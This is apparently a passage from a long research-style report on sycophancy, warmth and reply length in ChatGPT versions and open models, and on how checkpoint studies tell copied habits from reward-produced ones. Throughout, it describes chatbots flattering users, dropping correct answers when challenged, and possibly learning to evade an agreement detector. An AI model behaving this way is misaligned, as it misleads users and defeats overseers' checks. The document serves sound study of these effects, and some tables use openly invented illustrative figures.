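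Some changes are accidents. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends reasoning in its Standard and Light settings, because it had observed that users prefer faster replies. The same update shortened the Extended setting by mistake, and OpenAI restored it on 4 February. For those 25 days, nothing in the product showed users which reductions were intended.

### How GPT-5 became warmer

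OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 as ChatGPT's default model. According to Digital Trends, the company said GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. That could mean a fall from 30% of replies to under 10%, or from 3% to under 1%. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated how the default model responds to people in distress. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also gives a relative figure, reporting 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of what the company wanted.

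Particle.news' *OpenAI Softens GPT-5 After Backlash, Restores GPT-4o, and Accelerates Shift to GPT-6* reports that many users disliked GPT-5, complaining that it was cold and gave them less support. In response, OpenAI let paying users choose GPT-4o again and updated GPT-5's tone to make it "warmer and friendlier". Altman acknowledged that the company had mishandled the rollout.

The added warmth was clearly a deliberate product choice, because OpenAI announced it in response to a specific complaint. But this doesn't show that OpenAI had wanted GPT-5 to be cold. Its Model Spec already specified a warm default style, so the coldness was probably a side effect of the work against flattery, or of something else in the new model. GPT-5 may also have seemed cold partly by comparison with GPT-4o, which some of the people complaining had used for more than a year.

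The sycophancy of the restored GPT-4o is closer to a side effect that OpenAI tolerated. If OpenAI's comparison of sycophancy in GPT-5 and GPT-4o applies to the version it restored, that version was more than three times as sycophantic as GPT-5, and the company offered it anyway because subscribers wanted it.

Making GPT-5 warmer did not necessarily make it more flattering. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a warm tone had no significant effect on how strongly people felt they were right. To find out whether OpenAI's tone update also increased flattery, a tester would need to measure flattery just before and just after the update.

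### Changes in both directions

ChatGPT's manner has gone back and forth since then, as it had before GPT-5. The table lists changes reported in OpenAI's release notes, 9to5Mac's account of the models that followed GPT-5, and other reports discussed below.

| Date | Model | Change in manner |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | GPT-4o | More enthusiastic emojis |
| March 2025 | GPT-4o | Fewer emojis, slightly shorter replies |
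| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Less flattery, then a warmer tone |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Warmer and more natural |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats, then fewer teasing lines |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fewer overly long replies |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Luna | Much longer replies, then somewhat shorter and less flattering ones |
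| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | More concise than earlier models |

A flawed reward that always favoured longer replies would lengthen them every time the developer trained on it. If replies then became shorter, something must have counteracted that reward. Changes in both directions therefore suggest that people at the company were adjusting the trait, but they do not show which changes were deliberate.

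Emoji use looks most like something OpenAI was deliberately adjusting. In January 2025 the company announced that GPT-4o was using more emojis and asked users what they thought. Two months later it announced an update that used fewer.

Length looks more like drift followed by correction. A Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026), gives average reply lengths on HealthBench Professional, one of OpenAI's sets of health questions. When GPT-6 replaced GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT in early October 2026, Luna's replies grew from 2,920 to 5,289 characters (81%), and those of Sol, the model for most paid plans, grew from 2,894 to 4,360 (51%). Three weeks later OpenAI shortened Luna's replies by about 12% on the main HealthBench set. If the cut was the same on the professional set, Luna's replies were still about 60% longer than under GPT-5.6, so OpenAI corrected only part of the growth and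 accepted the rest.

OpenAI's guidance for developers shows a similar back and forth in length. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI described GPT-5.6 as generally more concise than GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra as tending towards detailed, formatted replies, and GPT-6.2 Astra as more concise than earlier models. It seems more likely that length varies between models for reasons OpenAI doesn't fully control, and that the company adjusts it afterwards, than that OpenAI wanted brevity in the summer, detail in the autumn and brevity again by November.

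A quick reversal can also mean that the developer overshot. OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational on 22 January 2026 and more measured on 10 February. The second update may have corrected the first, or the two may be unrelated, since a model can be both conversational and measured. The January change was a system prompt update, according to the entry's title, so OpenAI could make it without retraining the model.

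Developers can't always describe what changed between versions. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in August 2024, it reported that users tended to prefer the new version, but said it was still researching how to measure and communicate the differences in its replies. Flattery could enter a model through such an update without anyone choosing it.

### Faults that return

OpenAI has announced fixes for flattery at least three times, in the rollback of April 2025, with GPT-5, and in the Luna update of October 2026. Shortly before the Luna update, TechRadar's *'ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless'* found Reddit users divided over whether AI had become less sycophantic, and asked whether the flattery had declined or was just harder to spot. If a fault persists after several announced fixes, the developer probably doesn't fully control it. A company that liked the fault might still announce fixes for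 publicity, but it would have little reason to make them work.

Measuring every version with the same test would help separate the possible explanations. The table shows invented rates of flattery for four possible patterns.

| Pattern | Old model | After a fix | Next model | After another fix | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebound | 30% | 10% | 28% | 9% | Each new model acquires the habit again, and the developer suppresses it |
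| Steady decline | 30% | 20% | 12% | 5% | The developer is gradually removing the habit |
| No change | 30% | 29% | 31% | 30% | The fixes don't work |
| Overshoot | 30% | 10% | 20% | 20% | The developer went too far and settled on a higher level |

Some independent evidence suggests that chatbots did change between versions. Citing the *Wall Street Journal*, Digital Trends reports that researchers from City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, found that GPT-5.6 Sol did less to feed possible delusions or encourage unhealthy reliance on it. These results mostly concern vulnerable users, and a model could improve in such conversations while still overpraising a loss-making business.

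To tell a rebound from a steady decline, outsiders would have to test each new model before its developer corrected it, and they rarely have access to those versions. A rebound also wouldn't show where the habit came from.

A developer may have to correct a new habit soon after an old one. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant in response to complaints that ChatGPT sometimes talked to people as if they were in a crisis. The Indian Express' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT to cut 'cringe' replies and improve answer quality* reports that the company promised fewer "preachy disclaimers" and fewer phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath." Less than two weeks later, OpenAI updated the model again to reduce teasing lines such as "You'll never believe…". Critics could see these lines as bait to keep people chatting. The quick correction makes it less likely that OpenAI wanted them, but it would be weaker evidence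 if the company acted under pressure, and OpenAI didn't say whether it was responding to complaints.

### Free and paid plans

Infobae and Tom's Guide, citing OpenAI's release notes, report that the October update's shorter, less flattering answers went to users of the free plan and of Go, a cheaper subscription, and to people who hadn't logged in. Plus and Pro subscribers get the updated model only after using up their allowance of GPT-6 messages. This difference would be good evidence that OpenAI was choosing a different manner for each group of customers if they had all been using the same model.

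However, the plans use different models. The Decoder reported in August that Luna would become the default for free and Go users, while Plus and Pro subscribers had Sol. OpenAI can retrain Luna without changing Sol, and it may simply have corrected the model that needed it more. In early October, Luna's replies to the professional health questions were 21% longer than Sol's. Even after a 12% cut, they would average about 4,670 characters, against 4,360 for Sol. These figures suggest that paying subscribers do not have the more talkative chatbot, contrary to what Tom's Guide writes.

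There is less evidence on flattery. According to Infobae, the AI news site Mixed pointed out that OpenAI's announcement included no example conversations and no comparative results on the reduction in flattering language. Without such results for both models, the difference between plans is weak evidence about whether OpenAI wanted paying customers to receive more praise.

Cost and legal pressure may also have motivated the update. In August OpenAI promised free users unlimited text chats, and the update's shorter answers make that offer cheaper to provide. The update also came fifteen days after eight states sued the company over ChatGPT's agreeableness, among other things. The lawsuits could explain the reduced flattery, but a company acting mainly out of fear of the courts would probably have changed the paid model too.

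Comparing the plans has since become harder. Exame's *ChatGPT fica melhor em ler fotos e comparar preços com GPT-6.2 Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI began moving paid plans to GPT-6.2 Sol in ordinary chats on 23 November and didn't mention free or Go users in its announcement. A tester comparing free and paid ChatGPT that week could have been comparing different model generations.

### Comparing two versions fairly

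A tester can start comparing versions with the method described earlier for system prompts, including fixed questions, memory off and blind grading. The tester also needs to identify both versions by date, because a model's name isn't enough. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), two versions each of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna were in use at once in August. ChatGPT's ordinary chats used the August versions, while its Work mode and Codex still used the July ones.

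The tester should collect replies from both versions over the same days, alternating between them, so that a change of grader or settings affects both equally. This is possible only while both versions are available, and companies retire models, so anyone who expects to study a chatbot later should save its answers to a standard set of questions now.

In the app, collecting many replies can change which model writes them. A Plus subscriber who sent hundreds of questions to GPT-6 Sol in early November would have used up the allowance and received the rest of the answers from the updated Luna. The replies might then have become shorter and less flattering partway through the test, even though Sol hadn't changed.

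Small changes take many replies to detect. A tester needs about 850 replies from each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in flattery from 30% to 24%. The replies should cover a hundred or more questions, because 850 replies to the bread plan would show only how the versions handle that plan. Testing one version twice also helps, since any difference between the two runs is noise. Identical runs in *FIGS* differed by 3 to 5 points, so a single measured fall of 6 points wouldn't be very convincing.

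The tester should also measure control traits that the update had no reason to change, such as how often the model converts kilograms to pounds correctly. If flattery falls by half and the controls stay the same, the developer probably targeted flattery or something close to it. If the controls change too, the model has changed more generally.

OpenAI announced the October update as a change in length and flattery, and its health tests can help check whether anything else changed. Infobae reports that Luna's score on HealthBench, which OpenAI adjusts for length, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and from 27.2 to 22.8 on a harder version of the test. On a mental health test, Luna fell from 51.73 to 48.68, with a standard error of about 0.97 for the new version of the model. If the old version's standard error was similar, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in forty.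 So the update probably did more than remove words and compliments, unless the shorter replies left out details that the graders were looking for and the length adjustment didn't fully allow for this.

Developers' published comparisons need similar care. In its safety report on GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI notes that its scores for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ slightly from the scores published at launch. A chart could therefore show an older model's scores from after its developer had repaired it. OpenAI also runs these tests without the product's safeguards, so the results may not match what users see.

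### Bundled updates

Even a careful comparison measures only the combined effect of everything that changed between two versions. GPT-5.3 Instant, for example, had a new tone, but OpenAI also claimed that it made 26.8% fewer factual errors with web search and 19.7% fewer without it. OpenAI advertised fewer caveats too, but a more accurate model has less reason to hedge, so some of the drop might have happened without any change in style. GPT-6 Luna launched with a feature that answers some questions with diagrams and calculators, so even its word counts are hard to compare with its predecessor's.

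When a developer releases a new model and a new system prompt together, a tester can separate their effects by running each model, old and new, with each prompt. The table gives invented rates of flattery for two models and two prompts.

| | Old system prompt | New system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 40% |
| New model | 15% | 24% |

Users would see flattery fall from 30% to 24%, but the full table shows that retraining reduced it by 15 or 16 points and the new prompt added 9 or 10. A tester with only the 30% and 24% figures couldn't rule out that the prompt had reduced flattery and the retraining had done nothing. Filling in the table takes access to both models and the text of both prompts. This may be possible for Claude if the older model is still available, because Anthropic publishes dated prompts.

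The same prompt can also have a different effect on a new model. OpenAI advises developers who move to GPT-6.2 Astra to reconsider instructions such as "be concise", because the model is already brief. An operator who wrote that line to shorten GPT-6 Astra's replies and kept it could get curt replies that neither OpenAI nor the operator wanted.

When a developer makes several changes in training, outsiders can't separate their effects, because they can't retrain the model without one of them. The best they can do is look for narrow updates. For example, on 10 February 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant in ChatGPT and the API, and its notes describe only changes in style and in the quality and clarity of answers. A tester who had saved API replies from the week before could have asked the new version the same questions, with the same prompt, and compared the replies. The comparison would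 still measure the combined effect of everything OpenAI changed, including anything it left out of its notes.

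## How can copied habits be told from habits that reward produced?

The developers of the open model families OLMo and Tülu publish a saved copy of the model from each stage of post-training, so anyone can put the same questions to every copy and see at which stage a habit grew. Several teams have done this for agreeableness. It is the easiest of the four traits to score, because a reply either gives in to the user or doesn't.

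In the bread case, a tester would replay the exchange about postage on the base model, the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning and the checkpoint after reinforcement learning, and count how often each agrees that customers will pay extra. Testing base models takes some care because they have no settled role in a conversation. Yao and colleagues ran every checkpoint on both plain text and a chat format, and found that the format neither created nor removed the behaviour. But they had to leave the OLMo 2 base model out of their conversation tests because it stopped answering with a letter once the user replied.

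If agreement jumps between two checkpoints, the training stage between them increased it. Telling whether that stage copied the habit or rewarded it requires knowing how each kind of training changes how often a habit appears.

### How reward changes a rate

Let g be a score for the trait, here 1 if the reply agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. Under the training formula from earlier, the average of g over the trained model's replies is:

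average of g = sum of (p_start × g × e^(β × r)) ÷ sum of (p_start × e^(β × r))

Both sums run over every possible reply. To find how the average changes as β rises, differentiate with respect to β, which simply multiplies each term in each sum by r. The quotient rule then gives:

rate of change = average of (g × r) − (average of g) × (average of r)

The averages on the right are over the model's replies at the current β. That expression is the covariance of g and r, which is positive when replies with more of the trait tend to earn more reward. So a trait grows under reward training exactly when that covariance is positive. Shapira and colleagues prove this for any trait whose score stays within fixed limits.

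For a yes-or-no trait the covariance has a simple form. Let p be the share of replies that agree, and let D be the average reward of agreeing replies minus the average reward of the others. The average of g × r is p times the average reward of agreeing replies, and the algebra reduces to:

rate of change = p × (1 − p) × D

Suppose a model agrees with the baker 40% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, and agreeing replies always earn 0.5 more than the others.

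| β | Share of replies that agree | Rise per further unit of β |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 12 points |
| 2 | 64% | 11 points |
| 4 | 83% | 7 points |
| 6 | 93% | 3 points |

The rise slows because p × (1 − p) shrinks as p nears 0 or 1. A model that almost never agrees, or almost always does, gives few replies of the other kind for the reward to act on. Each unit of β adds the same amount, D, to the log-odds, so log-odds are better than percentage points for comparing stages that start from different rates.

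Anyone who has the supervised checkpoint and the reward model can estimate the effect on a habit before reinforcement learning begins. If 400 of 1,000 replies sampled from the checkpoint agree with the user and score 5.5 on average, while the other 600 average 5.0, the covariance between agreement and reward is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12. Agreement should then initially rise at a rate of 12 percentage points per unit of β.

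### Why copying stops

In supervised fine-tuning, the model incurs a loss whenever it gives a low probability to an example answer. If a share q of the examples agree with the user, and the model agrees with probability p, the average loss is:

−q × log(p) − (1 − q) × log(1 − p)

The slope of this loss with respect to the model's log-odds of agreeing is p − q. Training therefore raises agreement while p is below q, lowers it while p is above q, and stops when they are equal. If 64% of the examples agree, the model settles near 64% however long training continues. Reward has no such target, so as long as D is positive, more pressure produces more agreement, up to 100%.

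The two kinds of training therefore leave different traces across checkpoints, as these invented rates show.

| Checkpoint | Copied, reward indifferent | Produced mainly by reward | Copied, then rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 64% | 40% | 64% |
| After reinforcement learning, β = 2 | 64% | 64% | 83% |
| After reinforcement learning, β = 4 | 64% | 83% | 93% |

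At β = 2, the chatbots in the two middle columns both agree 64% of the time. The supervised checkpoint distinguishes them. Further training does too, because it strengthens the rewarded habit and leaves the copied one unchanged. In the last column, copying introduced the habit and reward strengthened it, so neither explanation is sufficient alone.

A tester can also increase the pressure toward high reward without training anything. In best-of-N selection, the supervised model writes N replies to the same prompt, and the tester keeps the one the reward model scores highest. If the model agrees 40% of the time and every agreeing reply outscores every other reply, the best of four agrees 87% of the time, because it fails to agree only when all four replies do (0.6⁴ = 13%). If the reward is unrelated to agreement, the figure stays at 40% for any N. Shapira and colleagues prove a covariance relation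 for this method too, using the reply's rank among the model's own replies instead of the raw reward. Outsiders can use the method only if they can run the reward model, which open projects often publish and companies don't.

Real supervised training comes close to the copying pattern. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on two public sets of example answers and saved copies along the way. They asked each copy 550 questions on contested topics such as immigration, collected five answers to each, and had GPT-4o label the answers as supporting, neutral or opposed. When they trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, the neutral share of its answers on immigration rose by 38 points and was near its peak after 9% of the training steps. On Alpaca, a synthetic set of task instructions,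 the same model's neutral share rose by only 1 point and its supportive share by 15. The shares moved quickly to a level that depended on the examples and then mostly stayed there.

Bhatia and colleagues then ran three preference-training methods on these models. They describe the further changes as small, but on climate change the supportive share rose by 20 points under one method and 27 under another, though by 1 point under a third. They attribute the weak effect to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers took much the same stances. In the covariance relation, this means D was close to zero. When they built a synthetic dataset whose preferred and rejected answers differed in stance, the same methods did change the models' values.

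### The February 2026 paper

The covariance relation comes from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, in which Shapira and colleagues trace agreement from raters' choices through the reward model to the trained chatbot.

Habits that reward produced begin with the comparisons that raters make. In a standard reward model, the difference between two replies' scores equals the log-odds that the first beats the second. To learn whether the model will favour agreement, we can pair each agreeing reply with a correcting one and average the log-odds that the agreeing reply wins. If the average is positive, and the model can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, agreement gets the higher score on average.

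A reward model can score agreement lower than correction even when agreement wins most comparisons, because a few agreeing replies that raters strongly dislike can outweigh many that they mildly prefer. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies beat a correction 60% of the time, and the remaining one in ten wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward model scores it slightly lower.

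Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that raters favour agreement because a reply that supports the user may feel kinder, or because the rater may share the user's mistake. Raters are most likely to share the mistake when they wrote the prompt, so the paper predicts more sycophancy when people rate replies to their own questions than when strangers rate them. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings come from users rating replies to their own questions, as the baker would if she rated advice about her own plan, but the paper doesn't test the conjecture.

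The gap in average reward also doesn't always predict the result of heavy training. Suppose every agreeing reply earns 1, while one correcting reply in ten is excellent and earns 3 and the rest earn nothing. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.3, and its share of replies rises from 40% to 45% at β = 0.5. But that share falls to 38% at β = 1 and 11% at β = 2, because heavier training increasingly favors the highest-scoring replies, which are corrections. A tester who measured only a lightly trained checkpoint would wrongly predict that heavy training increases agreement.

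The experiments used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or objects to the model's reply. A model generated 128 replies to each prompt, half under a system prompt telling it to support the user's stance and half under one telling it to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the replies. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. The share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user objected ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?") than when the user only suggested an answer.

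They next checked whether these gaps predict how behaviour changes under optimisation. As N grew, best-of-N selection made a supervised model more sycophantic on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the theory predicts that the same reward model will have opposite effects on the two sets of prompts.

There is less evidence from comparing actual checkpoints. Shapira and colleagues found that a supervised model with 8 billion parameters became more sycophantic after reinforcement learning, but their text doesn't give the size of the difference. The result needs explaining, because their reward models favoured correction on most prompts. Perhaps the reward gaps were larger on the prompts where agreement was favoured, or the model was less certain on those prompts. The reward used in training may also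 have differed from the three they measured.

Their remedy is the penalty on agreement mentioned earlier, which applies whenever a reply endorses a user's false claim. For a yes-or-no trait, the smallest penalty that works is:

penalty = (1 ÷ β) × log(M_agree ÷ M_other), or zero if that is negative

M_agree is the average of e^(β × r) over the starting model's agreeing replies, and M_other is the same average over its other replies. When every agreeing reply earns 0.5 more than every other reply, the penalty is 0.5 at any β. In the example with the rare excellent corrections, the penalty is 0.4 at β = 0.5 and zero at β = 1, so a developer who changes the training pressure has to recalculate the penalty.

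Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this penalty, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty lowered sycophancy under best-of-N selection. Any version needs a program that detects agreement, and they warn that a soft endorsement is hard to distinguish from neutrality. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

The theory assumes unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation, and real training has neither. A bigger problem for separating warmth, length and agreement is that the two system prompts used to generate the replies could change tone as well as stance. A reward model that gives confident, encouraging answers higher scores would favour the agreeing set even if it did not reward agreement itself, and the study did not control for the length or sentiment of the replies. Some of the 30–40% may therefore reflect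 a preference for warm prose.

### The dispute over base models

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether sycophancy starts with reward. According to Yao and colleagues, Ethan Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that training on human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. Jerry Wei and colleagues found the same habit in Google's larger PaLM base models in 2023, and instruction tuning made it stronger. But when the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of the Perez tests on OpenAI's base models that year, the models showed little or no sycophancy.

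The main evidence for the opposite view comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which found sycophancy in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. In existing preference data, replies that matched the user's views were more likely to be preferred. Both people and the reward models trained on their preferences sometimes chose a persuasive sycophantic answer over a correct one, and optimising replies to score well with such a reward model sometimes made them less truthful. These results show that reward can favour agreement, but not how agreeable the assistants were before reinforcement learning.

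More recent studies compare base and finished models directly and still disagree. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, inserted misleading cues, such as the user's guess or a fake earlier answer, into multiple-choice questions for five families of models. In four families, the finished model made at least 25 times as many switches from a correct answer to the cue's answer as the base model did. The Llama 3.1 base model switched 11 times and the finished model about 5,950 times.

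Qwen2.5 was the exception. Its base model gave in 5,580 times and its finished model about 3,680 times. Qwen2.5's developers had used earlier finished models to filter its pretraining text and write some of it, so the base model may have picked up an assistant's habits from that text, though Gupta and colleagues could not test this.

Yao and colleagues tested four of the same five families and found nearly the opposite when the user's claim came before the question. In that order, the finished models changed their answers less often than the base models. One possible reason is that Gupta and colleagues counted how many answers changed, and a base model that gets fewer questions right in their format has fewer correct answers to lose.

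Such counts also mix influence with confidence, so Yao and colleagues measure the two separately, in log-odds. The lead is how strongly the model prefers its own answer to the one the user suggests, and the push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. The answer changes only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a base model has a lead of 1 and a suggestion pushes it by 1.5, while the finished model has a lead of 4 and the same suggestion pushes it by 3. Only the base model changes its answer, although the suggestion moved the finished model twice as far. In their data, post-training made the typical lead about two to twenty times as large.

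Their figures are also a reason for caution about the claim that base models defer to users. A sentence that only mentions an option ("One of the listed options is B") moved the models 50% to 100% as far as a professor's endorsement of it. Much of the apparent deference may be a tendency to repeat whatever letter the prompt contains.

Base models mostly kept their answers when the user objected, while post-trained models gave up more than half of the answers they held loosely. When the user named another answer, post-trained models adopted it on 61–100% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12–52% when the same claim came before the question. Another team reports that base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters gave way about half the time when simply challenged, so even the finding that base models keep their answers isn't universal.

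The habit can also grow at different stages in different training recipes. In Tülu 3, the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning gave in most, and preference training then reduced the habit. In OLMo 2, it grew at every stage. So a rule such as "sycophancy comes from preference training" would hold for only one of these two open models.

### One model, three stages

Even within one model, the answer depends on which behaviour researchers measure. OLMo 3 went through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO) and finally reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Yang and colleagues found that validation and compliance rose most during supervised fine-tuning. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often the model dropped a correct answer under pressure, and found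 that this increased during DPO.

| What the test counts in OLMo 3 | Stage in which it rose | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Validation, indirect advice, acceptance of the user's framing (Yang and colleagues) | Supervised fine-tuning | 52.9% to 83.9% |
| Dropping a correct answer after a challenge (Blank and colleagues) | DPO | 12% to 32% |
| Agreement with the user's opinions (Yang and colleagues) | Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Up 11.7 points |

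The bread reply shows all of these behaviours. If OLMo 3 had written it, a single stage would probably not account for the whole reply.

In the top row, later training moved the rate by at most four points, but the rate started at 83.9%. A reward strong enough to raise a habit's rate from 40% to 64% would raise an 84% rate by less than 10 points, so a small change near the ceiling doesn't prove that the reward was neutral. On the log-odds scale, a four-point rise from 83.9% is about a third of the rise from 40% to 64%. Any reward for validation was therefore weak, or other parts of training offset it.

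### When the reward contains someone else's habit

Besides measuring checkpoints, Blank and colleagues retrained the model with different data. Retraining can show causes that comparing checkpoints can only suggest. To measure agreement, they used 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study answered correctly, and 11 follow-up challenges that ranged from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model correct itself immediately.

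About half of OLMo 3's preference pairs were made by a method called delta learning. A large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred answer and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer, so nobody had to judge which was better. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in when challenged. Retraining on these pairs alone produced a model that gave in 35% of the time. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, making the tiny model's answers the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6%.

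DPO has an implicit reward but no separate reward model. The reward that best explains the preference pairs is log(probability under the large model ÷ probability under the tiny model), so anything the large model does more often than the tiny one is rewarded. The developers wanted the large model's better answers, but this reward also favoured its readiness to give in. Across 15 retrained models, the logarithm of the ratio between the large and tiny models' rates of giving in explained about three-quarters of the variation in how often the retrained models gave in.

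This makes it hard to call the habit either copied or reward-produced. Another model had the habit first, so in one sense OLMo 3 copied it. But when Blank and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on the same preferred answers, agreement rose by less than half as much as under DPO. The rest of the increase under DPO came from the contrast between preferred and rejected answers. Six other methods that use such contrasts raised agreement at least as much as DPO did. I think the habit is closer to reward exploitation than to copying, because it grew mainly through a signal that scored it higher than the designers presumably wanted.

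Reading the data could not have revealed the cause. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in only 11 examples. A language model graded the pairs and marked 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones as agreeing with the user's stance. When just one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was preferred only 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 pairs that a detection method ranked as most responsible did not fix the problem.

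Bhatia and colleagues attributed the small effect of preference training in their study to preferred and rejected answers that looked alike. These results weaken that explanation, because OLMo 3's pairs also looked alike on agreement, yet its behaviour changed a great deal. The covariance relation still holds in principle, since it depends on the reward that training actually applies, and visible agreement in the training pairs was a poor guide to that reward.

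How developers choose the pairs also matters. Tülu 3's developers had a GPT model pick winners from many models' answers, and Tülu 3's rate of giving in fell slightly in the DPO stage, which matches what Yao and colleagues found. When Blank and colleagues rewrote Tülu 3's pairs with the large and tiny Qwen models, the rate more than doubled. They tested only models of 7–8 billion parameters and one kind of sycophancy, so the same shortcut might affect a much larger model differently.

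### What the checkpoints leave open

The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude release finished models without the earlier checkpoints, so outsiders can't apply these methods to the chatbots people mostly use. The companies could do so, and could publish the rates at each stage without releasing the models. Outsiders would learn more from even a short table of how often a chatbot gave in after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning than from thousands of conversations. Open models are a limited substitute because most of these studies used models of around 3 to 9 billion parameters, and a company's training recipe may differ from OLMo 3's as much as Tülu 3's does.

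A habit that grows during supervised fine-tuning may still have originated in reward. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which Bhatia and colleagues describe as prone to neutral, refusal-style replies. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 partly on human preferences, so a model that learns neutrality from WildChat may be copying a habit that reward produced in GPT-3.5. Developers also use the outputs of their own reward-trained models as training examples. The new model's checkpoints then correctly show that it copied the habit, but they don't show the reward that first favoured it in another model. Qwen2.5's base model suggests that models may even pick up such habits during pretraining.

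Finally, a habit that increases under reward may be one the developer wanted. Neither checkpoints nor conversations can show whether the developer rewarded it deliberately or by accident, so an investigator needs to know the reason for the reward. OLMo 3's case is fairly clear, because its recipe shows that the developers preferred one model's answers for their quality, and it doesn't include abandoning correct answers as a goal. For a closed model, the matching evidence would be the company's instructions to its raters and its notes on how it weighted each signal.

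## Do warmth, length and hedging call for different tests?

The checkpoint studies mostly measured agreement. Warmth, length and hedging are harder to score because some of each is useful, and the right amount depends on the question. A tester also has to know which way reward training pushes each trait. Reward training can increase agreement, but it usually makes a model express less doubt, and reward models now differ in whether they score longer answers higher. So reward exploitation may explain a chatbot's excessive flattery, while excessive caveats may be a product choice.

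### Warmth

If a developer chose warmth, we would expect its documents and prompts to include instructions to be warm, and we would expect the developer to restore warmth when it goes missing, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. If the model learned warmth by copying example answers, its tone should end up close to theirs. If a reward produced it, warmth should keep increasing as the model is trained harder on that reward, and it should appear even where nobody needs comfort, such as in a currency conversion. Misplaced warmth isn't conclusive, though, because example answers that are friendly about everything would have the same effect.

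People often treat a chatbot that is both warm and too agreeable as a sign that its developer trained it on approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether warmth alone could make a chatbot too agreeable. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 user-shared ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts. They then used supervised fine-tuning, without a reward model, to train five models on the rewritten replies, including GPT-4o and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The models' warmth rose sharply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, as one would expect from models learning to copy examples.

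The original and warm models answered questions on general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. In some versions the user also mentioned a feeling or a mistaken belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
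| The question and a wrong belief | 11 points |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

These are averages over models and tasks. The first is below the range of 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract, and the other three are near the bottom of it. Ibrahim and colleagues also checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard knowledge and mathematics tests, except for the smallest one, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the gap in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, the effect ranged from a 3-point increase in errors to a 13-point decrease.

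A warm and agreeable chatbot is much weaker evidence of a faulty reward if warm example answers can also make a chatbot more agreeable. Suppose an investigator considers the two explanations equally likely, and a faulty reward would produce such a chatbot 60% of the time. If warm examples would do so only 10% of the time, seeing the chatbot raises the probability of a faulty reward from 50% to 86%. If they would do so 40% of the time, it rises only to 60%.

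A company can also sincerely want warmth and ban sycophancy, and still get both. The warmth is a deliberate product choice, and the agreement is a side effect, either unwanted or tolerated. Giving user ratings less weight wouldn't remove agreement that came with the warm tone. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists.

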